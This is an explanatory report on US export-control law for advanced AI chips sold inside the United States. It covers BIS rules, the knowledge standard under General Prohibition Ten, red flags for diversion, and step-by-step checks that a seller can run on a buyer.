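# Customer checks and market monitoring for advanced AI chips sold inside the United States

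## How AI chips are sold in the United States and where export law begins

AI chips are the processors that data centres use to train and run artificial-intelligence models. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted where the most powerful ones can be sent, mainly to keep them out of China. The restrictions are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces. The official name for the chips is "advanced computing integrated circuits", and the rules cover them both on their own and inside a server.

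A company needs a licence from BIS to ship one of these chips to China, but not to sell the same chip to a buyer in Texas and deliver it there. Some American buyers have sent their chips on to China without the required licence, which export lawyers call diversion. How easy diversion is depends a good deal on how the domestic trade works and on how little most sellers know about a chip after selling it.

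### From the designer to the data centre

NVIDIA, a company in Santa Clara, California, designs most of the AI chips on the market but does not manufacture them. According to NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), foundries such as TSMC and Samsung produce the silicon wafers; Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron supply the memory; and contractors such as Hon Hai and Wistron handle assembly, testing and packaging. Most of this work happens in Asia, so chips for American data centres are usually imported.

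A server maker that buys an H100, a chip NVIDIA introduced in 2022, typically mounts it in a server with seven others. The server maker may then sell the server to a distributor, which sells it to a reseller, which sells it to the company that will run it. That company may use the server for its own work or rent out time on it as a cloud provider. Many chips pass through fewer companies, since NVIDIA also sells directly to large cloud companies and AI developers. Some pass through more, because a data centre that upgrades can sell its old servers to a broker.

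Each seller in the chain knows its own buyer fairly well and the buyer's buyer much less. NVIDIA has a contract and a delivery address for the server maker. For companies further along, which it calls indirect customers, NVIDIA has to estimate even the revenue, using purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data. The server maker knows which distributor ordered the machine and usually has the serial numbers of the parts inside. The distributor knows the reseller, and may learn the end customer's name if the reseller asks for a special price. Often only the reseller deals with the company that is supposed to run the server, and it knows about that company's plans mostly from what the company has told it. A cloud provider, at the end of the chain, knows who opened an account but may not know who is behind it or what they are computing.

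NVIDIA is more closely involved in the largest sales. Its engineers help cloud companies and large enterprises design their systems before they buy, and it has begun to financially back the buildings that house the hardware. In its filing for the quarter to 26 July 2026, NVIDIA (2026) disclosed that it had guaranteed leases at a campus in Pike County, Ohio, which will, with limited exceptions, host its hardware for one tenant, OpenAI. NVIDIA knows the site, the user and the power supply there years in advance, but has no comparable knowledge of an eight-chip server that a distributor sells from stock.

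### Where the customers are

NVIDIA's accounts are the best public evidence of where AI chips are sold, but they do not show where the chips are located. A sale has at least three addresses, which can be in three different countries: the billing address, the shipping address, and the customer's headquarters.

The gap between where NVIDIA billed customers and where it shipped products was widest in Singapore. In fiscal 2025, which ended in January 2025, NVIDIA booked $23.7 billion, or 18% of its revenue, to customers with a billing address there, while shipments to Singapore came to less than 2%. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026) says the company's geography "followed the invoice, not the chip". NVIDIA said customers used Singapore to centralise their invoicing.

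In fiscal 2026 NVIDIA switched to counting revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters, and it recalculated the earlier years. The two methods give quite different geographic breakdowns of the same sales.

| NVIDIA revenue, fiscal 2025 ($ billion) | By billing address | By customer headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.3 | 77.5 |
| Singapore | 23.7 | within "Other" |
| Taiwan | 20.6 | 23.6 |
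| China, including Hong Kong | 17.1 | 25.0 |
| Other | 7.9 | 4.4 |

Singapore all but vanishes. "Other" now comes to $4.4 billion in total, so at least $19 billion of the Singapore invoices went to companies with headquarters in the United States, Taiwan or China. At least $7.9 billion of the purchases by Chinese-headquartered companies had a billing address outside China. (These totals cover everything NVIDIA sells, including gaming cards, so they are not a measure of controlled chips.)

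Customers headquartered in the United States accounted for $149.6 billion of NVIDIA's $215.9 billion in revenue in fiscal 2026, or 69%, up from 59% the year before. Their share was 70% in the first half of fiscal 2027, though it fell to 62% in the second quarter, when sales to Taiwanese companies were three times as high as a year earlier.

The 69% figure assigns revenue by the customer's headquarters, and NVIDIA cautions that the end customer and the shipping location may differ from it. The figure is therefore not the share of chips that Americans bought for use at home. An American cloud company's data centre in Malaysia counts as American revenue, while a Taiwanese server maker's delivery to Texas counts as Taiwanese. The second error is large, since NVIDIA estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers in fiscal 2026 came from end customers in the United States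 and Europe. NVIDIA's accounts show that the American market is very big, but they give no figure for domestic sales in the sense used here, with seller, buyer and delivery all inside the country.

### Export, reexport and in-country transfer

According to BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*, a company's obligations depend on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, how the recipient will use it, and what else the recipient does. For goods, though, the ordinary licence requirements apply only to exports, reexports and in-country transfers.

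BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export first as "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States". BIS also counts two other kinds of transfer as exports, but neither covers the sale of a chip. The first is the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. A chip is a physical good, so selling one to a foreign national in Dallas is not a deemed export, although handing over its design files might be. The second occurs when a person in the United States transfers ownership or control of certain satellites to a foreign party, even if the satellites do not move. BIS therefore already treats a change of ownership as an export for some satellites, but not for chips.

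CustomsMobile's *§ 734.14*, a republished copy of the regulation, defines a reexport as a shipment from one foreign country to another. Shipping a server from Malaysia to China, for example, can need a BIS licence even if no American is involved.

An in-country transfer is a change of end use or end user within a single foreign country. The owner of the server in Malaysia could still need BIS's permission to transfer it to another company in Kuala Lumpur. BIS enforces this requirement. In January 2026, a European company paid $1.5 million to settle a case in which its Chinese subsidiary had transferred chipmaking items to a restricted factory inside China, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026).

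When a reseller in California ships a server to a buyer in Texas, the shipment is not an export, because the server stays in the United States, or a reexport, because it does not move between foreign countries. Nor is it an in-country transfer, which requires a change of end user or end use within a foreign country. As a result, BIS can require a licence for a handover between two firms in Kuala Lumpur but not for the same handover between two firms in Houston.

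An exporter needs a licence to send these chips abroad to a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. This requirement applies only to exports, whoever owns the buyer. A delivery in Ohio to a Chinese company's American subsidiary does not trigger it, because the chips have not yet been exported.

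The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) can still apply to a domestic sale. They cover goods located in the United States, and several of their prohibitions concern conduct other than shipping. The most important for a domestic seller is General Prohibition Ten, which forbids proceeding with a transaction knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur.

### Which chips the rules cover

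BIS keeps a catalogue of controlled goods, the Commerce Control List. AI chips have the entry 3A090, and computers that contain them have the entry 4A090. The main test is a measure of computing power called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. In each operation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The bit length is the size of the numbers it multiplies. The factor of 2 is included because the industry usually counts the multiplication and the addition separately, so in practice one can multiply the speed on the data sheet by the bit length. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

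NVIDIA's data sheet lists a speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers for the version of the H100 used in large servers. That speed assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros. The control list counts only the speed without sparsity, which is half as much, or about 989.5 trillion. MacTOPS is half of that, 494.75, so the TPP is 2 × 494.75 × 16, or 15,832. The TPP is the same for 8-bit numbers, because the chip is twice as fast on numbers half as long.

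The other measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres. It catches small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers. BIS set these thresholds in October 2023:

| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
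| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

A chip with a total processing performance (TPP) below 4,800 falls outside the entry if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres. At 4,800 or above, the intended market makes no difference, so NVIDIA includes the RTX 4090, a gaming card, among the products that need licences.

The H100 has more than three times the TPP of the top threshold, while the older A100, at 4,992, is only just over it. NVIDIA designed the H20 for Chinese customers, and its TPP of 2,368 is just under the 2,400 threshold. So in April 2025 the government told NVIDIA directly that it would need a licence for the H20 and for any other chip with the same memory or interconnect bandwidth. A chip below the thresholds can therefore still need a licence. Exporters classify their own chips, though they may ask BIS for a ruling, and an exporter that gets the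 classification wrong still needs the licence.

### The rules since October 2022

The rules have changed almost every year, and two of the best-known ones have spent much of their existence suspended or unenforced.

- October 2022: BIS puts AI chips on the control list and requires licences for China.
- October 2023: BIS adopts the TPP thresholds, adds several dozen countries, and covers companies with a parent in Country Group D:5.
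- 15 January 2025: the AI Diffusion Rule sets out a worldwide licensing system with three tiers of countries.
- 16 January 2025: the Due Diligence Rule imposes vetting and reporting duties on chip foundries and packaging companies.
- April 2025: the government requires licences for the H20.
- 13 May 2025: BIS announces that it will rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and stops enforcing it; guidance on the warning signs of diversion comes out at the same time.
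- 30 September 2025: the Affiliates Rule extends the controls on blacklisted companies to foreign firms in which they own 50% or more.
- November 2025: BIS suspends the Affiliates Rule for a year during trade talks with China.
- 13 January 2026: BIS replaces its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips going to China.
- May 2026: BIS reminds exporters that companies with headquarters in China are still subject to the licence requirement.
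- 10 November 2026: the Affiliates Rule is due to take effect.

Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reported that the last of these dates required no further action from BIS unless the trade talks led to another delay. The review, from July 2026, also noted that BIS had not yet removed the AI Diffusion Rule from the Code of Federal Regulations, fourteen months after disowning it, while the Due Diligence Rule remained in force. None of the listed rules required a licence for an ordinary sale inside the United States.

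### What happens before the border

The licence requirement applies to the export, so it falls on whoever sends the chip abroad, who may be the fourth or fifth owner in the chain described above. An exporter has to file a customs declaration, which gives the government at least a claim about what is leaving and for whom. A domestic sale requires no such filing. Suppose a server passes from its maker to a distributor, then to a reseller, then to a small company that ships it to Hong Kong under a false description without applying for a licence. Only that last company needed one. If the earlier sellers didn't know about the plan, their sales were lawful and left no trace in BIS's records.

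NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing NVIDIA's chips and, as Caro reports, that "along the path, there are sources of leakages". Sales totals are too coarse to show where chips are being diverted. Members of the largest scheme in Morrison Foerster's review allegedly used sham buyers and American warehouses. The scheme involved at least $160 million worth of chips over more than two years, about a tenth of one percent of what customers headquartered in the United States spent with NVIDIA in fiscal 2026 alone.

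## What a seller must do on a sale inside the United States

A company that sells AI chips to an American buyer for delivery in America does not need a licence. If nothing about the order looks suspicious, it may also take the buyer's word about what the chips are for. But it must not make the sale if it knows that someone will export the chips illegally. "Knowing" covers more in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) than in ordinary speech, and most of a domestic seller's legal risk comes from this broader definition.

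### General Prohibition Ten

Under BIS's *General Prohibitions*, people may deal in goods subject to the EAR without a licence unless a rule expressly requires one. Most of the ten prohibitions it lists concern exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, so they do not apply to a sale between two firms in Texas.

General Prohibition Ten of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) can apply to a sale inside the United States. It covers sixteen kinds of conduct, including selling, financing, storing, transporting and servicing an item, as well as exporting and reexporting it. A seller breaks the rule only when it does one of these things knowing that someone has violated the EAR with that item, is about to, or intends to.

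If a broker tells a distributor's salesman in California that four servers are going to Shenzhen and that nobody has applied for a licence, the distributor violates General Prohibition Ten by completing the sale. On the rule's wording, the sale is a violation even if customs officers stop the crates at the port, because an intended violation is enough. The rule also covers past violations, so a company that repairs a server knowing that someone exported it illegally last year commits a violation of its own.

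Under the parallel provision in BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures*, § 764.2(e), a seller would have difficulty arguing that it is not liable because it sold an item in California and exported nothing. The provision covers items that someone has exported or is about to export, and also any item "otherwise subject to the EAR", which includes every AI chip in the country. It applies to negotiating such a deal as well as closing it.

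### What counts as knowledge

Under BIS's *Definitions of Terms*, a seller has "knowledge" of a circumstance if it positively knows that the circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur, or if it is aware of "a high probability" that the circumstance exists or will occur. BIS can infer that awareness from evidence that the seller consciously disregarded facts it knew or wilfully avoided learning facts. The same definition applies where a rule uses "reason to know" or "reason to believe", which a lawyer might otherwise read as weaker standards.

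BIS attaches no percentage to "high probability". A post on NYU's compliance and enforcement blog reduces the standard to one question, "What did you really think was happening?" The standard has been in the EAR since 1996, according to the post, and in the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act since 1988. Enforcers use it under that act against companies whose agents pay bribes for them. Chip sales raise a similar problem when a company deals with an intermediary and would rather not know what happens next.

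Carelessness alone is not knowledge under this definition. A distributor did not know about an export if it had no facts pointing to one and had not gone out of its way to avoid such facts. ECTI's *How Export Regulations Impact Domestic Activities* (2023), an explainer from a compliance training company, warns that a domestic seller could violate General Prohibition Ten by going ahead when it knows or merely suspects that the buyer will ship to China or Iran without a required licence. That is sensible advice, but it is stricter than the regulation's test, since people can suspect things they don't think are very likely. However, by the time a seller has to argue about how strong its suspicion was, the chips will already have turned up in China.

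### Causing or aiding someone else's violation

Section 764.2(b) bars anyone from causing, aiding, abetting, inducing, procuring, permitting or approving an act that the export rules prohibit. A Texas reseller that relabels AI servers as ordinary computers so that a customer can get them past customs has aided the customer's violation, even though the customer does the exporting. Conspiracy, solicitation and attempt are separate violations, as is any transaction a company enters into with intent to evade the rules.

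Unlike General Prohibition Ten, § 764.2(b) does not mention knowledge. Read literally, it might apply to a seller whose innocent sale made a smuggler's shipment possible. BIS would still have to show that the seller caused or aided the violation, and a good-faith sale to a buyer who lied is a weak example of either. That reading would also be hard to reconcile with BIS's advice that sellers may rely on what customers tell them. Still, the text gives BIS more latitude to act against sellers than General Prohibition Ten does. For a criminal conviction, prosecutors must prove that the seller acted wilfully.

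Two other prohibitions can affect a domestic seller. One is General Prohibition Four, which requires everyone to comply with the denial orders that BIS issues to cut named people off from export dealings. These orders can prohibit some transfers inside the United States. The standard wording that ECTI quotes forbids helping a denied person acquire an item that "has been or will be exported from the United States". A chip that stays in the country would not meet that description, but a seller whose buyer is on the denied-persons list has a very good reason to stop and ask questions before selling.

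General Prohibition Seven forbids Americans to support certain weapons programmes and military-intelligence users in countries including China. BIS says that support can be prohibited even if it does not involve an export. This prohibition, too, applies only if the seller knows what it is supporting or BIS has told it.

### BIS's know-your-customer guidance

BIS explains how companies should act under the knowledge standard in Supplement No. 3 to Part 732 of the EAR, usually called the "Know Your Customer" guidance. It dates from 1996, and BIS has added to it several times. It has six steps:

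1. Look for red flags, meaning abnormal circumstances which suggest that the goods may be going to an improper use, user or destination.
2. If there are any, ask about the end use, the end user and the country where the goods will end up. If there are none, go ahead.
3. Do not cut off information that would normally reach the company.
4. Make sure that employees know how to handle a red flag, and that senior staff get to evaluate it.
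5. After asking, look at all the information again and decide whether there is a satisfactory explanation.
6. If concerns remain, drop the deal, or send BIS the information and wait.

In the sentence of the guidance that matters most to a domestic seller, BIS writes that if there are no red flags and no rule expressly says otherwise, exporters have "no affirmative duty" to question or check what the customer has told them. In that case, exporters may rely on the customer's statements and even repeat them in official documents. Exporters also have licensing duties, so it would be odd if a seller that exports nothing had a greater duty to investigate.

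If a reseller tells a distributor that it needs eight servers for a hospital group in Ohio, and nothing else about the order is strange, the distributor can fill it without calling the hospital group, looking up who owns the reseller, or asking later whether the servers arrived. A smuggler with a plausible story and a respectable-looking company can therefore buy chips without any seller breaking a rule. Proposals to make customer checks mandatory are mainly meant to close this gap.

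A red flag changes the seller's position. It then has "a duty to check out the suspicious circumstances", and the customer's word may no longer be enough. BIS lists 29 examples. Some are of little use on a domestic sale, such as an abnormal shipping route or equipment that is too advanced for the destination country. Others fit it well:

- The customer is reluctant to discuss what the product is for.
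- The product does not suit the customer's line of business.
- The customer has little or no business background.
- The customer offers cash for something expensive that buyers normally finance.
- The customer turns down routine installation, training or maintenance.
- The final destination is the address of a freight forwarder, a company that arranges shipping for others.
- The customer is evasive about whether the product is for domestic use, export or reexport.

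BIS gives another example that mentions AI chips by name: an order whose ultimate owner or user is uncertain. It considers this uncertainty a particular concern for advanced computing items because suppliers would typically know who will own or use them. In May 2025, BIS published further warning signs specific to AI chips.

The last of the six steps does not fit domestic sales well. BIS suggests that a worried seller submit what it knows as a licence application or in another form that BIS specifies, but a domestic seller has no export to license. It can call BIS's enforcement office, whose number is in the guidance, or refuse the order.

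### Self-blinding and what employees know

A seller that sees no red flags does not have to ask questions, but it may not deliberately avoid information about the sale. BIS calls this self-blinding and gives the example of a company that instructs its sales staff to tell customers not to discuss the end use, end user or destination. Such a policy would not protect the company from liability, and BIS would usually treat it as an aggravating factor. It would also be good evidence of the "willful avoidance of facts" from which BIS can infer knowledge.

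The difference between not asking and self-blinding can be small. A distributor whose order form has never had a box for the end user has simply not asked, but one that removes the box after getting an awkward answer is in a worse position, because BIS is concerned with information that reaches a company in the normal course of business. Companies in this trade receive a good deal of such information. For example, a reseller may name the end customer to get a special price, an engineer may visit the site, or a buyer may call for support from an unexpected time zone.

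What those employees learn may count as the company's own knowledge. BIS warns in the guidance that an employee's knowledge "can be imputed to a firm so as to make it liable". It therefore wants companies to have procedures for passing such information to responsible senior officials, and it could regard a lack of such procedures as self-blinding.

It is unclear when an employee's knowledge counts as the company's. Export Law Blog points out that neither the definition of knowledge nor § 764.2 addresses when a company, as opposed to a person, knows something. The warning about employees appears in guidance that BIS says does not change or interpret the EAR. A company could reasonably dispute that it knew about a customer's plans if a salesman had deliberately hidden them from his managers, but it would have a harder time if a technician had reported the problem and nobody had read the report.

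### What is binding, and what no rule requires

BIS's know-your-customer guidance is not binding, although it uses the word "duty" and BIS prints it next to the binding rules in the Code of Federal Regulations. Ignoring a red flag does not by itself violate General Prohibition Ten, because if the chips stay in Texas, for example, there is no violation for the seller to know about. But if the chips go to China, the red flag becomes evidence that the seller knew about the violation, and BIS says that a company that proceeds despite an unexplained red flag takes this risk.

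BIS has taken the same approach to banks, which also handle transactions without exporting anything. *New BIS Guidance to Financial Institutions on Best Practices for Compliance* (Abdelhady, 2024) reports that BIS told banks that certain red flags may be enough to count as knowledge. BIS recommended that banks ask high-risk customers to certify that they have adequate export controls, but it did not expect banks to verify the certifications. A bank may not rely on a customer's statement if it has reason to know the statement is false.

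| Rule | Status | What it means on a domestic sale |
|---|---|---|
| General Prohibition Ten and § 764.2(e) | Binding | No selling or servicing with knowledge of a violation |
| § 764.2(b) | Binding | No causing or aiding another person's violation |
| General Prohibition Four | Binding | No dealings that a denial order prohibits |
| General Prohibition Seven | Binding | No knowing support for certain weapons and military-intelligence users |
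| Recordkeeping | Binding | Five years for transactions subject to the EAR |
| Truthfulness | Binding | No false statements to BIS, for instance in an investigation |
| Six steps and red flags | Guidance | Not a separate offence, but evidence of what the seller knew |
| Reporting other people's violations | Voluntary | The seller may tell BIS |

Whether the recordkeeping rule covers domestic sales is less clear than the table suggests. BIS lists it among the final steps for exporters, after the customs filing, but the rule's wording covers "transactions subject to the EAR", not only exports. A chip seller would be wise to keep its domestic invoices, delivery records and emails with customers for the full five years, because failing to keep required records is itself a violation.

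As of December 2026, none of BIS's rules appears to require any of the following for an ordinary domestic sale of AI chips:

- a licence, or advance notice to BIS
- a customs declaration, or the destination statement that exporters put on their invoices
- a routine report of who bought the chips or who bought them next
- verification of the buyer's identity, ownership or plans when there are no red flags
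- a check after delivery that the chips are where the buyer said they would be
- a report to BIS when the seller learns that someone else has broken the rules.

BIS's 2026 measures have not changed this. In January BIS revised its licensing policy for chips going to China, tying those licences to the volumes that a company ships to American customers. BIS can therefore learn something about domestic sales from companies that apply to export to China, but not from a reseller that never applies. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which BIS issued in May, covers exports to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents.

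The largest change came on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, Macau or Country Group D:5. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 758 H100s. The requirement applies to exports, reexports and in-country transfers, so a sale within the United States does not trigger it. BIS (2026) said the rule targets remote access through data centres in third countries. The same rule removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule from the regulations.

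Under the Affiliates Rule, one red flag does create a duty to investigate ownership. A company that knows a foreign party to the transaction has blacklisted owners must find out how much of that party they own. BIS suspended this duty until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). Even when in force, the duty concerns foreign entities, so it does not require a seller to investigate the owners of an ordinary American buyer.

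### Routed exports and deemed exports

Some exports look like domestic sales because the seller delivers to an American address. In a routed export, the foreign buyer arranges the shipment out of the United States, and the seller may simply hand the chips to the buyer's forwarding agent at an American warehouse. Under BIS's definitions, the agent can count as the exporter and may then be responsible for the licence.

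The transaction is still an export, and a seller who knows that the shipment lacks a required licence cannot go ahead. But if an American company buys servers for its own use and decides a year later to send them to its Tokyo office, the original sale was domestic and the American company is the exporter.

A few deliveries that sound foreign are not exports. BIS does not treat shipments between the states and Puerto Rico or other American territories as exports. Handing an item to a foreign embassy in Washington is an export under the rules for weapons, but ECTI notes that the EAR have no equivalent rule for physical goods.

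A seller can make a deemed export without shipping anything. If an employee releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, even by showing it to them or talking about it, BIS treats the release as an export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. American citizens, green-card holders and people with refugee or asylum status are not foreign persons.

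A company that sells finished servers may never have anything of this kind to release, since this part of the definition excludes even compiled software (object code). A chip designer is more likely to make such a release, because its engineers may email controlled design files to a customer's foreign staff.

### Four sales

Suppose an American start-up founded eight months ago orders four servers on lease to train a medical-imaging model, for delivery to a data centre in Virginia where it rents space. The seller needs no licence and may believe what the start-up has said. The order could still raise a red flag because the company has "little or no business background". That is true of most start-ups, and the founders' names, a funding announcement or the contract with the data centre can easily explain it. With an explanation like that, the seller can ship. It should keep the paperwork for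 five years, but it has no duty to visit the data centre.

A Delaware subsidiary of a Chinese company can buy the same servers for use in Texas. The licence requirement for companies with Chinese parents covers only exports, so it does not apply. The subsidiary is also not a "foreign person", because BIS uses that term for companies that are neither incorporated in the United States nor organised to do business there, regardless of who owns them.

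The seller still cannot sell if it knows that the subsidiary plans to ship the servers to its parent without a licence. It should check for denial orders, and it may need a licence to share controlled technical information with the subsidiary's Chinese engineers. The subsidiary will need a licence to move the servers to another country later, and BIS generally presumes denial for companies with a Chinese parent. If the seller learns of such a move in advance but hears nothing about a licence, it has a red flag to resolve.

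The answer is less clear when a reseller asks a distributor for ten servers and will not name its customer. The reseller often has an innocent reason, since it may fear that the distributor will go to the customer directly. But an order for AI chips whose ultimate user is unknown is one of BIS's red flags. The distributor would gain little by arguing that BIS addressed that example to exporters and transferors, because General Prohibition Ten applies to sellers too, and the same facts would be evidence against a seller, an exporter or a transferor.

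So the distributor has to ask about the customer. The reseller could name the customer to the distributor's compliance staff, who would promise not to tell the sales team and could confirm that the customer exists and has somewhere to put ten servers. BIS does not specify how much proof is enough. A bare assurance that the customer is American probably isn't, since the distributor still wouldn't know who will use the servers. If the reseller still refuses, the guidance points towards turning down the order or going to BIS. A distributor that ships anyway has not necessarily broken the law, because one refusal may not amount to awareness of a high probability of illegal export, but it will be much easier to accuse if the servers end up in Shenzhen.

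Suppose a buyer in Texas takes delivery of its servers and six months later asks the seller to repair one, mentioning that its Hong Kong affiliate is having trouble with it. The original sale was lawful if the seller had no knowledge of a violation at the time. But the repair is a new act, and General Prohibition Ten covers servicing. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster notes, so if the server is in Hong Kong, someone needed a licence to send it.

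The remark alone does not prove that the server has moved, because the affiliate's staff might be using a machine in Texas over the internet. The seller should ask where the server is, check the serial number, and ask for a copy of the licence if the server has left the country. BIS has a red flag for this kind of request, where a customer wants servicing and there is doubt about whether anyone obtained the required licence. The doubt is greater if BIS would normally refuse a licence for the chip.

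If the server went to Hong Kong without a licence, the seller must not repair it. BIS is unlikely to give permission, since Abdelhady reports that it does not generally authorise transactions that General Prohibition Ten forbids. BIS made a concession in May 2026 for data centres that may have received chips without a required licence. Hogan Lovells says that, until further notice, the guidance issued that month did not require them to stop using or servicing the chips. A seller would be taking a risk by reading that as permission to repair a server smuggled to Hong Kong.

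The seller may report the buyer but does not have to. It must, however, take the conversation into account in later sales to that buyer, even if only a support technician heard it. BIS has told banks that what they learn after one transaction can give them knowledge in later ones with the same customer, and the same reasoning applies to a chip seller. If the buyer in Texas orders another ten servers, the seller can no longer rely only on the buyer's word that they will stay in Texas.

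## Checking a buyer, step by step

BIS does not prescribe a procedure for checking an American buyer of AI chips. Its five-page *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (13 May 2025) comes closest, listing eleven red flags, seven "due diligence actions" and the contents of a customer certification. *Rescind and Replace* (2025), a review by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes BIS's approach as an attempt to get companies to adopt stricter voluntary checks by threatening enforcement. Skipping a check does not itself break a rule, though it may later count as evidence of what the seller knew.

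BIS wrote the guidance mainly for exporters and did not arrange the items as a procedure. The table lists them in the order a domestic seller would probably use them. "Domestic and foreign" means that BIS's wording expressly covers American customers, for example with the phrase "wherever located". "Exports" means that the wording assumes someone is exporting the chips.

| Step | Item in BIS's guidance | Type | Customers covered |
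|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the buyer | Received no controlled chips before October 2022 | Red flag | Domestic and foreign |
| | Received some before then and many more afterwards | Red flag | Exports |
| | Hardly exists online, or has suspicious differences between its English and other websites | Red flag | Domestic and foreign |
| | Has the same address as a blacklisted party, or a similar one | Red flag | Not stated |
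| | Has an address in a country that needs a licence | Red flag | Foreign |
| | Check the date of incorporation | Action | Not stated |
| Trace ownership | Headquarters or ultimate parent unclear or undisclosed | Red flag | Not stated |
| | Check the ownership structure | Action | Not stated |
| Find the end user and address | Delivery or installation address unknown | Red flag | Not stated |
| | Only a home address, for more chips than one person would use | Red flag | Domestic and foreign |
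| | End user's address is a law office, virtual office or shipping company | Red flag | Domestic and foreign |
| | Consignee's business would not need many AI chips | Red flag | Not stated |
| Test the order | Check the end user, end use and line of business | Action | Not stated |
| Obtain a certification | Tell the customer about the licence rules | Action | Domestic and foreign |
| | Get an end-user certification | Action | Domestic and foreign |
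| | Cloud provider cannot affirm that no user has its headquarters in China | Red flag | Domestic and foreign |
| Verify the site | Data centre cannot affirm that it has the power, cooling and space | Red flag | Exports |
| | Get a written attestation from the data centre | Action | Exports |
| | Check whether the site can run over 10 megawatts of AI servers | Action | Not stated |

BIS counts the missing address and the unclear headquarters as one red flag. It recommends the actions for new customers and for cloud providers, especially outside Country Group A:1, which consists mostly of American allies. BIS worded the power check for exports, but it is probably the most useful item on the list for a domestic seller too, because a server needs as much electricity in the United States as it does abroad.

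### Identify the buyer

The seller needs the buyer's legal name, address, website and line of business and, if the buyer is new, a copy of its business licence. It should check these details against the state's company register, then search the Consolidated Screening List, which combines several US government blacklists. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Due Diligence Measures Highlighted in BIS Guidance*, BIS encourages companies to screen customers against this list and to research unfamiliar ones thoroughly.

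The seller should search for the buyer's address as well as its name, because people who register a company under a new name may keep using their old office. A match is weak evidence, since a large office building can have hundreds of tenants, so the seller should find out whether the two companies have anything else in common.

The red flag about October 2022, when the chip controls began, is harder to use and is weak evidence on its own. BIS applies it to domestic customers who "never received exports" before that date, but buyers inside the country don't receive exports from the United States, so BIS presumably means purchases. Even then, the flag covers every company founded since and every older one that took up AI late. Arnold & Porter point out that sellers would have to monitor their transaction flows to notice purchasing patterns, and a distributor sees only its own sales.

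Identification can also fail when the company is real but the person placing the order does not work there. The seller can guard against this by calling the company at a number found independently, not the one on the order form. The file should show later reviewers, such as a BIS investigator or the seller's own auditor, who searched for what, on what date, and with what result. If it holds only the buyer's form, a reviewer will conclude that nobody checked it.

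### Trace ownership to the ultimate parent

Next, the seller asks for a chart of everyone who owns the buyer, up to the ultimate parent, with documents for each level. Suppose a Delaware company belongs to a Singapore company, which belongs to a Cayman Islands company run from Shenzhen. Each company's papers may show only its direct owner, so a seller that stops after one level would record a Singaporean owner and miss the headquarters in China.

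A parent company in China does not prevent a domestic sale, but it gives the seller reason to ask more about where the servers will stay. After BIS issued its May 2026 guidance on exports to companies with Chinese parents, Holland & Knight (2026) advised exporters and resellers to check the corporate structure and headquarters of customers and end users. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) recommends that exporters also analyse "ultimate beneficial ownership", meaning who ultimately owns the company.

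BIS's guidance does not define "headquarters" or "ultimate parent", or cover cases such as a 30% Chinese shareholder. BIS has since taken a broader view for exports in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), its November rule on overseas data centres, where it expects exporters to look for any direct or indirect ownership or control from Country Group D:5 or Macau. The Affiliates Rule's 50% test would not help with an American buyer, and BIS has postponed the rule again, until 10 January 2027, in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). A domestic seller has to choose its own ownership cut-off, and should write it down before a large order gives it a reason to be lenient.

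Nominees are the main weakness of this step. If an American friend holds the shares on behalf of someone in Shenzhen, every document will name the friend. The payment may reveal more than the share register. For example, if a company with one American shareholder and no revenue pays from an account in another company's name, the seller should ask why. A reviewer would check the file for the level at which the ownership chart stops and the document that justified stopping there.

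### Establish who will use the servers, and where

A server order can involve a buyer, an end user, a delivery address and an installation address, and the seller should record all four separately. Delivery to a warehouse is normal if an integrator will assemble the racks there, but it is a problem if nobody can say where the racks will go next.

A seller can easily check most of BIS's red flags about addresses with a map and a phone call. A packaged DGX B300, one of NVIDIA's eight-chip servers, weighs about 208 kilograms according to NVIDIA, so a virtual office could not realistically take delivery of twenty. But many honest companies give their lawyer's address as their registered office, which is harmless if they also give the address of a data centre where the seller can confirm that they rent space.

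In a direct sale, the seller can put these questions to the company that will run the servers. In a sale through a reseller, it is safer for the end user to sign a certification and the reseller to pass it on, because the seller can then contact the end user directly. If the reseller only certifies that it has done its own checks, the seller has nothing to examine except the reseller's reputation.

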